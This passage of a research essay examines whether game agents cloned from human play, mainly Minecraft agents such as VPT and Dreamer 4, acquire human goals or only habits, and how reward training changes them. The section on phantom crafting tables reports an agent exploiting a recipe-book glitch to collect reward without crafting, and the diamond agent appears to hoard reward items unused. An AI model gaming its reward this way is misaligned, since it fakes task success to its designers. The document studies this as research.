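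A player who falls into a pit on the way to a tree will climb out because they still want the log. The cloning loss doesn't reward getting the log, but the clone may have learned to climb out from players who fell into pits. Returning to the same tree after an accident that is rare in the training data would therefore be better evidence of a goal than recovering from a common one.

Researchers disagree about how separate drift is from causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues think that confusion often causes the failures that others attribute to drift. For example, one of the simulated walkers in Wen and colleagues' experiments fell over because its right knee kept repeating the previous movement. But Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, mention a dissenting analysis, according to which there is no causal confusion and the failures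 come from the shift in situations that a policy's own actions cause.

### Whether better data and inputs would solve the problem

A defender of imitation could reply that these are faults in the recordings and the choice of inputs. A clone trained on every situation it might meet could not drift into an unfamiliar one, and it would not learn to rely on misleading signs because the recordings would include cases where they fail.

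The standard remedy for drift is a method called DAgger. The clone plays, an expert shows what she would have done in the situations it reaches, and her actions are added to the training data. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020), which describes an entry in a Minecraft competition, names drift and causal confusion as known weaknesses of cloning, but the entry couldn't use DAgger because the rules prohibited additional data. The cloned agent still came fifth of the ten finalists.

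Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, used a form of this remedy for a network that plays many 3D games. When the network got stuck, a person took over and brought it back to a normal situation. These corrections made up less than 1 percent of more than 8,300 hours of recorded play. Pfeifer and colleagues improved on plain cloning by 15 to 46 percent without new data. At each step, their policy looks up the most similar recorded situations and bases its action on what the experts did there.

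Yue and colleagues also offer the best evidence that scale reduces causal confusion. In a toy version of the braking problem, deeper networks learned faster to brake for the obstacle and ignore the dashboard light. For the game-playing networks, the researchers replaced some frames with frames from other scenes, left the record of past actions unchanged, and measured how much the predictions changed. Networks with more parameters and more training data generally relied more on the screen, except when the dataset was very small. This is good evidence that the larger networks weren't simply copying past actions, but weaker evidence that they used the right parts of the screen, since misleading cues like the dashboard light also appear there.

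Guo and colleagues describe a problem that no amount of data can fix. A large robot model proposes an action, and a small network learns from a human operator's interventions how to correct it. The researchers prove that if the small network receives the proposal as an input, its task becomes equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch. The network can cancel the proposal exactly and must then learn the operator's whole action from a handful of examples. The researchers therefore withheld the proposal. With two hours of human data, the corrected robot succeeded in 53.3 percent of attempts at a socket-insertion task, compared with 10.0 percent for the large model alone.

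This supports the defender's point about inputs, but somebody had to work out which input to remove. Guo and colleagues conclude that causal confusion remains a hazard, because nobody has shown that a fix for one case works in another. For example, Wen and colleagues' method trains the policy to discard information about the previous action that doesn't help predict the next one, so its designers must know in advance that the previous action is the problem. De Haan and colleagues' method is more general. It trains a policy that can work with any subset of its inputs, then finds the right subset by asking an expert or by seeing which one earns the most reward. The expert and the reward both provide information about the task that the recordings lacked.

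Other researchers record more of what the demonstrator was attending to or thinking. *GABRIL* (2025) uses gaze data during training to steer a clone's focus toward what people were looking at. The Game-TARS researchers asked players to explain their thinking aloud at three or more key moments per minute and trained the agent on these explanations together with the actions. In Minecraft tasks, the finished agent succeeded 63 percent of the time when it reasoned at selected moments, 55 percent when it didn't reason at all, and 45 percent when it had to reason at every step.

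In one maze in the shooter Quake, the player has to press three red buttons on the walls to unlock a door. Without instructions, Yue and colleagues' network consistently failed to press all three. The researchers had expected this, because skipping a button is only a slight departure from what the expert did, even though it leaves the door shut. When they gave the network the text "press the red button", it got through the maze much more often, though they ran only five trials per condition. The network could press the buttons, but copying players who wanted the door open had not been enough to make it press all three.

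## What the cloned agents do before they are given any reward

Baker and colleagues tested the foundation model by letting it play 2,500 hour-long games of survival mode with no task and no reward. It chopped down trees, turned some logs into planks and occasionally made a crafting table. It hunted animals, killed zombies at night, ate berries and mushrooms, made dye from flowers, swam, and took rare items from chests in villages. It even did "pillar jumps", in which a player climbs by repeatedly jumping and placing a block underfoot.

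Each of these activities looks purposeful, but together they produced little. The model made an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for paid players. It also made some sticks but no tools, and it got no further along the sequence that leads to a diamond pickaxe.

Hafner and colleagues later ran the same model through 1,000 hour-long games. It collected a log in 82 percent of them, made planks in 31 percent and made a crafting table in 1.7 percent. In the games where it got a log, it took nine minutes on average. A person who has planks but no tools usually makes a crafting table next. The clone did this in only about one in eighteen of the games where it had planks.

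The cloned agent may have been clumsy rather than aimless. Making planks takes one log in one square of the crafting grid, while a crafting table needs a plank in each of four squares. An agent that wanted a table but was bad at moving items with the mouse would also get stuck after making planks.

### Whether a mixed crowd explains the aimlessness

The foundation model may have had no goals, only patterns such as attacking whatever trunk is in front of it, or it may have had too many goals. Some players in the videos were building castles, others were exploring caves, and many were well into a series and had made their crafting tables episodes ago. A clone that samples its actions from this mixture, with a six-second memory, could easily start on one player's project and continue with another's. If mixed goals were the problem, more training on players with similar goals should help.

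The early-game model is a good test of whether the mix of players in the training data explains the shortfall. It was the foundation model trained further on 3,000 hours of people who had recently arrived in a new world, all taken from the original 70,000 hours of video. It crafted 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks as the foundation model, and collected 4.3 times as many logs. Baker and colleagues saw it improve at old behaviors but show no new ones. In Hafner and colleagues' games, it made a crafting table 4.7 percent of the time. Proficient players do this within about a minute, so the mix of players seems to explain only a small part of the shortfall.

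The house-building model improved far more. It made 213 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model, 59 times as many planks and 7 times as many logs. It also made the first wooden and stone tools, and it raided villages and hunted more often. Baker and colleagues report its crafting rates but not how many houses it finished, so their numbers don't show whether it was pursuing its demonstrators' goal of building a house.

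The builders' shared purpose may not explain this improvement, because their recordings also differed from the web videos in other ways. They came from the same version of the game that the researchers used for testing. Many of the builders made tools in the first two minutes, so the recordings contained many examples of what the model later did. They also contained the builders' real keypresses instead of the labeling model's guesses. The real keypresses probably mattered least. When Baker and colleagues cloned early-game videos using labeling models of varying quality, crafting stopped improving once the labeling model had about 100 hours of training data, and their final labeling model had 1,962 hours.

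The published figures are not quite consistent. If the foundation model made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, the house-building model made about 40, seven times as many as paid players. This would make sense if 0.19 were a misprint for 0.019. The house-building model would then have made about four an hour, and the foundation and early-game models 0.019 and 0.048, close to what you would expect from Hafner and colleagues' 1.7 and 4.7 percent of games. Paid players would have made tables nearly 300 times as fast as the foundation model, rather than 29 times.

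Free play is also a poor guide to what a clone knows how to do, because further cloning brought out skills that the foundation model had learned but didn't show in free play. The model's free play stopped improving a third of the way through training, but the longer that training had gone on, the better the model did after further cloning on the house-builders' recordings. A network trained from scratch on those recordings did much worse. Stone tools appeared only when the original training had used all 70,000 hours, though this comparison isn't entirely fair because the versions trained on less data were also smaller networks.

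### Why the smallest model played best

Baker and colleagues trained the foundation model in three sizes, with 71 million, 248 million and 500 million parameters. The largest was the best at predicting what people in the web videos did next, but the smallest did best in free play and even made a few wooden tools. After further cloning on the house-builders, the order reversed and the largest played best.

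The researchers suspect that this happened because the test game looked slightly different from the web videos, and the larger networks had come to depend on visual details that only the videos had. Recordings of people paid to play normally, made in the same version of the game as the tests, support this. Before further cloning, the smallest network was the best at predicting the actions in these recordings. After just a few steps of cloning on a separate set of house-building recordings, the largest was the best. Size may not be the only cause, since the largest network also went through its training videos 30 times and the others only 15. Its loss on the paid players' recordings had started to rise after the seventh pass.

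If the researchers are right, the foundation model played aimlessly partly because it had trouble recognizing what was on the screen, so its free play is weaker evidence that it lacked purposes. The comparison also shows that a clone can get better at predicting what people do even as it plays less effectively.

### Asking for something in words

Players often say what they are about to do, and about 17,000 hours of the video came with captions. Baker and colleagues gave these captions to a half-size foundation model as an extra input and continued the cloning. They divided the videos into 30-second pieces and paired every frame with all the words spoken in its piece, plus the line before and the line after. Then they replaced the captions with fixed phrases such as "I'm going to collect seeds" and ran 1,000 five-minute games with each.

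Some phrases worked. The model traveled farther when the phrase was about exploring or finding water. It gathered more seeds when the phrase mentioned seeds, more oak logs when it mentioned wood, and more dirt when it mentioned dirt. It also gathered a lot of dirt when the phrase was about digging. But the researchers couldn't get it to pick flowers or hunt. They also watched games with the phrase "I'm going to make a house" and weren't convinced that the model did more to build one than it did with other phrases.

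In another experiment, the researchers opened a crafting window, supplied various materials and asked the model for a particular item. The request had no significant effect on what the model made. When they asked for a wooden pickaxe but the model had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one. Players with those materials rarely want the weaker tool, so the model was doing what players usually do next.

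A caption is one more clue to the player's purpose g in the mixture formula. If the model used it that way, the clue was strong enough to affect whether it gathered wood or dirt, but too weak to override the usual order of crafting. A simpler explanation is that players tend to talk about wood while chopping it, so the model could have learned to chop when the word appears without inferring what anyone wants. This would help explain why the phrases worked best for activities that repeat one action. Building a house takes many different actions, most of them more than 30 seconds away from any mention of a house. Captions are also noisy labels, since players often talk about things other than their next move, and the experiment can't show what a clone would do with better ones.

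### Building a house for human judges

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes a harder test of house-building, the 2022 MineRL BASALT contest. Its 63 teams had to produce agents for four tasks that are difficult to score automatically: finding a cave, making and photographing a waterfall, penning animals, and building a house in a village. For the house task, an agent had twelve minutes and a supply of building materials. It had to build in the village's style, in a suitable place, without damaging the village. Human judges watched videos of two agents at a time and chose the one that did better.

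The organizers supplied a baseline agent, which was VPT after further cloning on recordings of people doing the task. They converted the judges' choices into scores with an average of zero. On the house task, two expert players scored 2.28 and 2.34, the cloned baseline −0.42, and an agent that pressed keys at random −1.16. The baseline was about a fifth of the way from random play to human play. A mixture of different projects in the house recordings can't explain this low score, because everyone in them was trying to build a house. More training might have helped, since the rules limited the finalists to four days on a single graphics card.

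The winning team scored 1.11 on the house task, using a cloned VPT model to move around and hand-written routines to build pillars, walls and doors. The third-placed team improved on the baseline by programming some of the points at which an agent should change what it was doing. For instance, after pouring out its bucket of water, the agent was supposed to start climbing down the mountain to photograph the waterfall. A person climbs down because she wants a good view of the waterfall she has made, but the programmers had to tell the agent to do this after pouring the water.

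Milani and colleagues found that all the agents could get around the world, but differed mainly in how well they placed blocks and how coherently they acted. In *BEDD*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) analyzed the judges' answers to more detailed questions and found that no learned agent beat people on any of the qualities they asked about. The people who recorded house-building for the contest took six and a half minutes on average. Over that time, a policy that remembers only a few seconds has to keep recognizing the project from the half-built house in front of it.

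### Telling a clone what the player was doing

Hafner and colleagues give the clearest evidence on whether clones struggle because they don't know which goal to pursue. They trained new networks on 2,541 hours of gameplay that OpenAI had paid people to record. For cloning, they used the parts in which a player accomplished one of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe. One clone saw only the game, while another learned from the same recordings but also received a label naming the task. When the labeled clone played, the researchers supplied the labels from a hand-written list of 25 steps, which began with ten logs and ended with diamonds.

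They then repeated the comparison with a network that had first learned to predict the next frames of video from the players' actions, which made it a rough simulator of Minecraft. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the labeled version of this clone inside its own simulation, producing the agent they call Dreamer 4. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 hour-long games in which each agent obtained a given item.

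| Item | VPT early-game model | Clone without labels | Clone with labels | Video-trained clone without labels | Video-trained clone with labels | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 71.4 | 97.3 | 92.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 33.8 | 86.5 | 77.3 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 8.8 | 53.8 | 38.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
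| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 16.9 | 29.0 |

The labels raised the success rate for the stone pickaxe from 8.8 to 53.8 percent and cut the average time to the first log from 11.9 minutes to 1.8. The clone without labels was trained on the same people chopping the same trees, so it can't have lacked examples. It apparently spent much of its time on other things that players do. Even the unlabeled clone with video training, which was far more skilled, tended to stop partway. It got iron ore in 22 percent of its games and made a furnace in 28 percent, but smelted an ingot in only 1.2 percent.

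This is good evidence for the mixed-crowd explanation, and it makes the early-game model's modest improvement look less decisive. Unlike the labels, choosing videos by their stage in the game doesn't specify what the player wants from one minute to the next.

But the list of labels also served some of the functions of a goal. It tracked the agent's progress and put the steps in the right order, so the clone never had to remember that it was after diamonds or work out that cobblestone would help it get them. The clone may not even have treated a label as a purpose, since the label for crafting sticks could simply trigger the mouse movements that usually go with it. The experiment shows that a clone can carry out a supplied plan, but not that it has acquired the plan's goal.

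Video prediction helped almost as much as the labels. It raised the labeled clone's success rate for the stone pickaxe from 53.8 to 89.4 percent, compared with 76.7 percent for a clone built on Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on a great many images and texts. VPT was not trained to predict video, and the grid experiments by Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this may also have made it harder for the network to represent subgoals.

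The reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for completing whichever task the label named. It hardly affected the early items, which the labeled clone already obtained almost every time. It helped more with later items, raising the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29 percent. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7 percent of its games, while none of the clones found any. It also reached the iron pickaxe in 13.3 minutes on average, down from 17. Cloning does not train a network to be faster than the people it copies, whereas Hafner and colleagues' rewards counted for less the later they came.

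Hafner and colleagues say they used a hundredth of VPT's data, but their comparison uses the 270,000 hours of video OpenAI collected before filtering. VPT trained on about 70,000 hours, roughly 28 times as much as Dreamer 4. The new agents also received much sharper images of the game, which probably helped them use the crafting menus.

### Cloned game agents in 2026

Most of the newer cloned agents take written instructions, so researchers can test whether they do what someone asks. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares many of them on OpenHA, a set of Minecraft tasks that involve gathering, crafting and fighting. VPT can't read instructions and completes 3.5 percent of the tasks, presumably when it happens to do the right thing anyway. An agent trained on about 145 hours of human play with instructions completes 31.5 percent. The paper's own agent,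 Script2Play, completes 69.6 percent. Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model from Google, completes more than any of these, at 82.7 percent.

Script2Play learned by cloning programs rather than people. A language model wrote small games, as well as programs that could play them using information not shown on the screen, such as the exact position of every enemy. Liu and colleagues kept only the recordings in which a program completed its task. Many of the games came in pairs with the same scene but different instructions, such as shooting all the red targets or all the blue ones. The clone had to use the instruction to predict what the program would do in these games.

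They also compared human and scripted demonstrations by training two copies of the same network on about 8.7 hours of recordings each, covering the same tasks. One copy learned from OpenAI's paid players and the other from the programs. On tasks that neither had trained on, the copy that learned from the programs had a success rate 10 to 18 percentage points higher at every stage of training. From its second pass through the data, it also beat a third copy trained on 40.4 hours of human play, although the third copy was better at using menus. Cloning apparently works better when each action serves the stated purpose, and human players, unlike the programs, pause, wander and change their minds.

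Agents cloned from human play have also had trouble in unfamiliar games. Liu and colleagues compared several of these agents on five games from the OmniGameArena collection, where a perfect score is 1. Magne and colleagues trained the cloned network NitroGen on many different games, and Yue and colleagues did the same with Open-P2P.

| Agent | Training data | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours of human play | 0.064 |
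| Open-P2P | More than 8,300 hours of human play | 0.037 |
| GameScaling-9B | 1,600 hours of human play | 0.361 |
| Script2Play | 150 hours of scripted play | 0.640 |

The networks differ in size and in what they were trained on before any gameplay, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the training data. They do show that training on tens of thousands of hours of human play doesn't guarantee an agent that can work toward a new game's objective.

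Script2Play's mistakes suggest that it also relies on habits. One of the five games requires the player to dodge hazards and stay on a platform. A version of the agent trained only on dodging games scored 0.744 on it. When Liu and colleagues added obstacle-course games to the training data, the score fell to 0.427 because the agent kept moving forward and fell off sooner. Adding combat games reduced the share of dodging games just as much but did not cause a similar drop. The agent also struggled in levels of the shooter Doom where it was told to kill enemies but had to find ammunition and health to survive. A player who wants to kill enemies looks for ammunition without being told to. However, Script2Play sees only the current frame, so it may have failed because it couldn't remember where it had looked.

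In *HISTEVE 1.0*, Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent's skill at short tasks from its ability to pursue a long one. After imitation alone, their Minecraft agent completed 50 percent of a set of short tasks. Extra training on facts about Minecraft raised this to 65 percent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 81 percent. On long tasks, where the agent received only the final objective, its success rates at the same three stages were 7, 14 and 14 percent. Reinforcement learning made the agent more reliable at short tasks but did not help it reach distant goals.

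The agent completed more of the long tasks when Tang and colleagues put the trained network under the control of a separate planner, a general-purpose language model with a written record of what the agent had achieved so far. The planner chose the next step, checked whether it had worked and tried something else if it hadn't. With the planner and its checks, the agent completed 25 percent of the long tasks, compared with 11 percent when it moved to the next step after a fixed time. Its success rate on short tasks rose only slightly, from 81 to 85 percent. The cloned network pressed the keys in both cases, but the planner kept track of the goal.

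## How training on rewards for diamonds changed the agent

In free play, no cloned VPT model got further than stone tools. Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train some of these models to make a diamond pickaxe. The main run took about six days and included 1.4 million games, or roughly 233,000 hours of play. This is more than three times as much as the web video used to train the foundation model.

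The finished diamond agent makes an iron pickaxe in most of its games. The rewards may have strengthened a goal that the network had already learned from players in the videos who wanted diamonds. The rewards may instead have given the network a new goal, or joined its habits into a longer sequence without adding any goal.

### What the rewards paid for

The researchers wrote the list of rewards by working backward from the diamond pickaxe through everything needed to make it, down to logs. They also added coal, which players burn as fuel, and torches, which light up caves and keep monsters from appearing. Items near the end of the sequence earn larger rewards. Items that players need in bulk earn smaller rewards apiece, so that the agent wouldn't pile up planks when it should be making a crafting table.

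| Item | Number that earns a reward | Reward for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 |
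| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | No limit | 8/3 | 8 for three |
| Diamond pickaxe | No limit | 8 | 8 for one |

The agent earns 40 points in a game if it gets everything on the list, including three diamonds and one diamond pickaxe. It earns more points for further diamonds and diamond pickaxes, with no limit.

Each item is on the list because of what people do with it, but the agent earns a reward only for obtaining it. This sometimes encourages the wrong behavior. A player who has just made a wooden pickaxe should spend a few seconds picking up her crafting table, because she will need it again to make the stone pickaxe. But the agent gets the cobblestone reward fastest by leaving the table behind and digging straight down.

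### Four training runs

Baker and colleagues compared four versions of the training, running each once. All used networks half the size of the full foundation model. The KL penalty in the table discourages the agent from drifting away from the action probabilities of the clone it started as.

| Starting point | KL penalty | Average reward at the end | What the agent learned to get |
|---|---|---|---|
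| Random network | No | Almost none | A few sticks |
| Foundation model | Yes | About 13 | Everything up to furnaces and iron ore |
| Early-game model | Yes | About 25 | Everything, including the diamond pickaxe |
| Early-game model | No | No more than about 4 | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |

The agent that started from a random network found that breaking leaves sometimes yields a stick, but it never learned to collect logs reliably. Training on rewards alone was nearly useless with a human player's mouse and keyboard controls, because random keypresses rarely produced anything to reward.

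Starting from the foundation model solved that problem, but the agent got stuck later because it never learned to smelt iron ore into ingots. Everything up to the furnace is worth 8 points without coal and torches, and the ore is worth 4, so an average of 13 fits an agent that usually got as far as the ore. The researchers think the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt anything, even with all the materials in hand, for the reward to reinforce smelting.

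The early-game model did much better, which is a little surprising because it had shown no new skills in free play. Its different probabilities were apparently enough to get the agent past the furnace.

In preliminary runs with somewhat different settings, the researchers also started training from the house-building model, which could already make stone tools. It earned more reward at first, but after 800,000 games the early-game model had overtaken it and showed signs of smelting iron. One possible explanation is that cloning the house-builders had made smelting even rarer, since a basic house doesn't require iron.

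The diamond agent came from the early-game model with the penalty. The next table compares it with people the researchers asked to make a diamond pickaxe.

| Item | Diamond agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% of games | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent beat people at the first two items but fell well behind on the third, the diamond pickaxe. People who found a diamond went on to make the pickaxe about four times out of five, while the agent did so about one time in eight. The agent may often have found fewer than the three diamonds it needed, or found them with little time left. It had also practiced this last step much less than the others because it rarely had the diamonds.

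### How the KL penalty preserved human habits

The penalty is a number ρ multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

ρ · KL(π_pt, π_θ) = ρ Σₐ π_pt(a) log [π_pt(a) / π_θ(a)]

Here π_pt is the original clone, which stays fixed, and π_θ is the policy being trained. The penalty is zero when the two agree, and it grows without limit as the new policy's probability of taking an action the clone sometimes takes falls toward zero. The researchers started ρ at 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after each round of training, so it had fallen to 0.027 after about 4,000 rounds.

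Suppose the agent is standing at a furnace with iron ore and fuel. The clone smelts the ore 1 percent of the time, smelting earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns nothing. A policy that smelts with probability p then scores

p − ρ [0.01 log(0.01/p) + 0.99 log(0.99/(1 − p))]

With ρ at 0.2, the best policy smelts about 80 percent of the time. It incurs a penalty of 0.31, but its expected reward rises from 0.01 to 0.80. With ρ at 0.027, the best policy smelts 97 percent of the time. So a clear reward can override what players usually do, even when the penalty is at its strongest.

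If nothing the agent can do at the furnace earns a reward, the best policy is the clone itself, which still smelts 1 percent of the time. Training of this kind usually includes a bonus for varied actions, which would push the agent toward pressing keys at random when no reward is available. VPT deliberately replaces that bonus with a penalty that pushes the agent toward acting like a person, because human behavior is much more likely than random keypresses to lead somewhere new. But the penalty also preserves human habits wherever changing them wouldn't earn more reward, so human-looking behavior in the diamond agent isn't good evidence that the agent shares the human reasons behind it.

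Without the penalty, the agent learned to get only the four items that the early-game model could already make. Baker and colleagues suspect that it forgot how to make the rest. While it was being rewarded for chopping trees and making planks, it got no reward for the actions needed to make a pickaxe, and the changes to the network may have erased those skills before the agent could use them. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the run without the penalty also used a learning rate about seven times lower, the best of five that the researchers tried. At the usual rate, the agent without the penalty didn't even learn to collect logs.

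Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence for forgetting in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, which cites VPT's penalty as one safeguard against it. They started with a network that had learned to play NetHack, a dungeon game, by imitating a hand-written program called AutoAscend. The network scored about 5,000 points and rarely left the first level. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse, but reinforcement learning with a penalty of the same form as VPT's raised its score to over 10,000.

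The researchers also checked for forgetting directly by starting the agent deeper in the dungeon, at points that AutoAscend had reached. The penalty consistently improved the agent's play on the fourth level. It worked less well on the Sokoban level, a box-pushing puzzle that gives no immediate reward but leads to valuable equipment. The penalty applied only to situations from the agent's own games, and early in training those games didn't reach the puzzle. Rehearsing AutoAscend's recorded moves worked better on that level.

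In another experiment, a simulated robot had to complete four tasks in a row, starting with hammering in a nail. The network could already do the last two, but it forgot them while learning the first two. When it relearned how to push an object around a wall, it pushed it differently. Wołczyk and colleagues found that it gave the original network's movements a lower probability than before. An agent that seems to have inherited a skill may therefore have lost it and relearned it from rewards.

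### Actions that the clone never tries

In the furnace example, the rarity of smelting in human play has little effect on the best policy. Even if the clone never smelted, the best policy with ρ at 0.2 would still smelt 80 percent of the time. The difficulty is discovering that smelting leads to reward. An agent that smelts on 1 percent of its visits to a furnace will soon discover this, but one that smelts in only one of every ten million games probably won't within 1.4 million games.

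In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove that ordinary cloning can rule out this kind of discovery. If the demonstrator sometimes smelts but the recordings don't include it, a clone that matches the recordings gives smelting a probability of zero. However long it practices, it never tries smelting and so never learns what reward smelting brings. A network like VPT's would give smelting a tiny probability instead of exactly zero, but the effect is much the same.

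Their remedy allows for habits of the demonstrator that the recordings missed. In the simplest case, it adds one to the count of every possible action. Suppose there are five actions, and the recordings show a situation 20 times without anyone smelting. The ordinary clone gives smelting a probability of 0, while the adjusted one gives it 1/25, or 4 percent. If the recordings showed the situation 2,000 times without any smelting, the adjusted probability would be only 0.05 percent. The adjustment therefore adds the most variety where there is little evidence about what the demonstrator does.

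Adding random actions everywhere would also make the agent try every action, but it would play worse where the recordings make the right action clear. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that a mixture of the ordinary and adjusted clones avoids this trade-off. Before any training on rewards, the mixture's guaranteed performance is about as good as the ordinary clone's, and it still tries the demonstrator's rarer actions often enough to learn from the rewards they bring. Reinforcement learning that started from such clones worked better in tests with simulated robots and a real robot arm.

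The same limit applies to purposes, because rewards could only strengthen a purpose that at least sometimes affected the foundation model's actions. If the model sometimes played like someone searching for diamonds, rewards could make it do so more often. But the cloned models made no iron tools in free play, so if the rewards did strengthen a purpose, they had to start with a more modest one, such as collecting wood.

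### Phantom crafting tables and unused torches

The agent's mistakes give some idea of what it had learned. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behavior, describes a mistake that the VPT paper leaves out. Jeff Clune, a member of the VPT team, co-wrote the collection.

Minecraft's recipe book helps players fill in the crafting grid. If a player clicks on an item in the book and closes the inventory before the grid fills, the item can appear in her inventory without being crafted. She can't use it, and the game doesn't count it as crafted, but VPT's reward program counted it as obtained. An agent that started from the foundation model learned to collect the reward for a crafting table this way, which left it without a real table for making a pickaxe.

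Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers thought this trick was the main reason training from the foundation model failed before the agent could make even a wooden pickaxe. This doesn't match the run in the VPT paper, in which the agent got as far as mining iron ore. The agent might have earned a reward for a phantom furnace, but it needed a real stone pickaxe to mine the ore. The trick may have dominated a different run, or only part of that one.

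Someone who wants a crafting table to make tools would soon notice that the phantom table was useless and try again, but the agent kept doing what had earned the reward. This counts against the idea that it had adopted the players' reason for making crafting tables, at least when it started from the foundation model.

An agent that started from the early-game model didn't use the trick. The researchers suggest that the early-game videos had made it more likely to craft things properly. It could therefore go on to make tools and collect larger rewards, which it couldn't have done with a phantom table. The proper crafting may have come from human play, but the rewards favored it too, so an agent that cared only about its total reward would also have made real tables if it knew how.

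Baker and colleagues found that the diamond agent rarely placed torches or used coal as fuel, although both items were on the list because of these uses. But the agent must often have collected them, because everything else up to the iron pickaxe is worth only 20 points, and it averaged about 25. Diamonds alone could make up the difference only if the agent found about nine in every game where it found any. Most likely, it gathered coal and made torches for the reward, then left them in its inventory. People make torches to light up caves, and the agent seems to have learned the part of this behavior that earned a reward.

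Torches may not be worth the time in a ten-minute game, so their absence doesn't show that the agent had no purposes of its own. The researchers wrote the list based on what they thought would help, and the agent may have found that it didn't need everything on it. It also burned old wooden pickaxes as fuel once it had moved on to iron tools, which is a sensible use of an item that would earn no more reward.

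### Looking for trees wherever it is

In *GROOT*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested the diamond agent on 30 short Minecraft tasks, such as building a snow golem. They report that wherever they placed it, it first looked for trees and prepared to mine diamonds. It had also lost most of the skills it didn't need for getting diamonds.

Human judges watched pairs of 30-second clips and chose which player, human or model, did better at the task. On the resulting scale, human players scored 34.2, the early-game model 22.2, the foundation model 20.7 and the diamond agent 19.2. None of the three VPT models could take instructions, so they were bound to do badly. The margins of error were almost 1 point either way, so the diamond agent's gap with the foundation model is less certain than its gap with the early-game model. If anything, the training made the agent worse at everything except the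 route to diamonds.

The KL penalty didn't prevent this. It had become weak by the end of training, and if it covered only situations from the agent's own games, as in the NetHack experiments, it would have done little to protect skills the agent had stopped using. The agent always headed underground in its games, so it had few chances to practice shearing a sheep.

The search for trees looks like the best sign so far that the agent had a goal of its own, though a habit of starting each game by finding a tree would look the same. The foundation model did whatever players might do in its surroundings, while the diamond agent started the same project everywhere. But the diamond agent had begun every training game in a new world with an empty inventory, and logs were the first item on the usual route. Cai and colleagues mention the behavior only in passing, and they give no counts or examples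 of what the agent did when it couldn't find a tree.

### Diamonds without any human play

An agent can also learn the whole route without seeing anyone play. DreamerV3 started with no human data, unlike its successor Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues trained on recordings of people playing. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) gave DreamerV3 rewards for 12 items leading to a diamond and let it play games of up to 30 minutes. Like Dreamer 4, it practiced inside a learned simulation, but it learned that simulation from its own games. Every copy they trained found diamonds within 100 million actions, while VPT's main run lasted 16.8 billion.

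DreamerV3 had an easier task because it used the simplified controls from a series of Minecraft competitions, which didn't require dragging items around a crafting menu with a mouse. The researchers also made blocks easier to break, since an agent that samples each action from its probabilities has trouble holding a key down for long. VPT's randomly initialized network made almost no progress with a player's full controls. The two results are compatible because VPT relied on skills from human play to find the rewards, while DreamerV3's easier task let it find them without those skills.

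The game's rules mostly determine the order of the route. Any agent that learns to collect these rewards will chop wood, then dig for stone, then look for iron, whether or not it has trained on 70,000 hours of human video. The diamond agent's route is therefore weak evidence about whether it inherited human goals.

Human behavior that neither the rules nor the rewards require would be better evidence of inheritance. Baker and colleagues noticed that the agent explored caves, dug in efficient patterns and returned to crafting tables it had placed earlier. It may have learned all these behaviors from people, but each also helps it collect rewards. Nobody has compared the details of these behaviors with DreamerV3's play to see which appear only in an agent that has copied people.

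### Whether the rewards selected a purpose, added one or lengthened a habit

In the mixture formula, an ideal clone acts some of the time like a player who wants diamonds and some of the time like a player who wants a house. Raising the weight on the diamond seekers can't by itself explain how rewards changed the agent, because the finished agent doesn't play like people who are trying to make a diamond pickaxe. It makes iron pickaxes more reliably than they do, seldom uses torches and rarely turns its diamonds into a pickaxe. Reweighting may have played a part early on, when the agent needed to act like players who collect wood and make tools, but the finished agent's play also required a good deal of further learning.

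The researchers wrote the list of rewards to lead the agent to a diamond pickaxe, but training barely connected its early actions with diamonds. Each reward lost 0.1 percent of its value for every action that came before it. A reward one minute away counted for 30 percent of its value, and one ten minutes away for 0.0006 percent. When the agent chopped its first log, a diamond pickaxe at the end of the game was worth about 0.00005 points to it, and the log itself was worth 0.125. The value of chopping came mainly from the log and from the planks and tools that would soon follow. The rewards could therefore have taught the agent to want each of these things when its turn came, without teaching it to want wood for the sake of diamonds.

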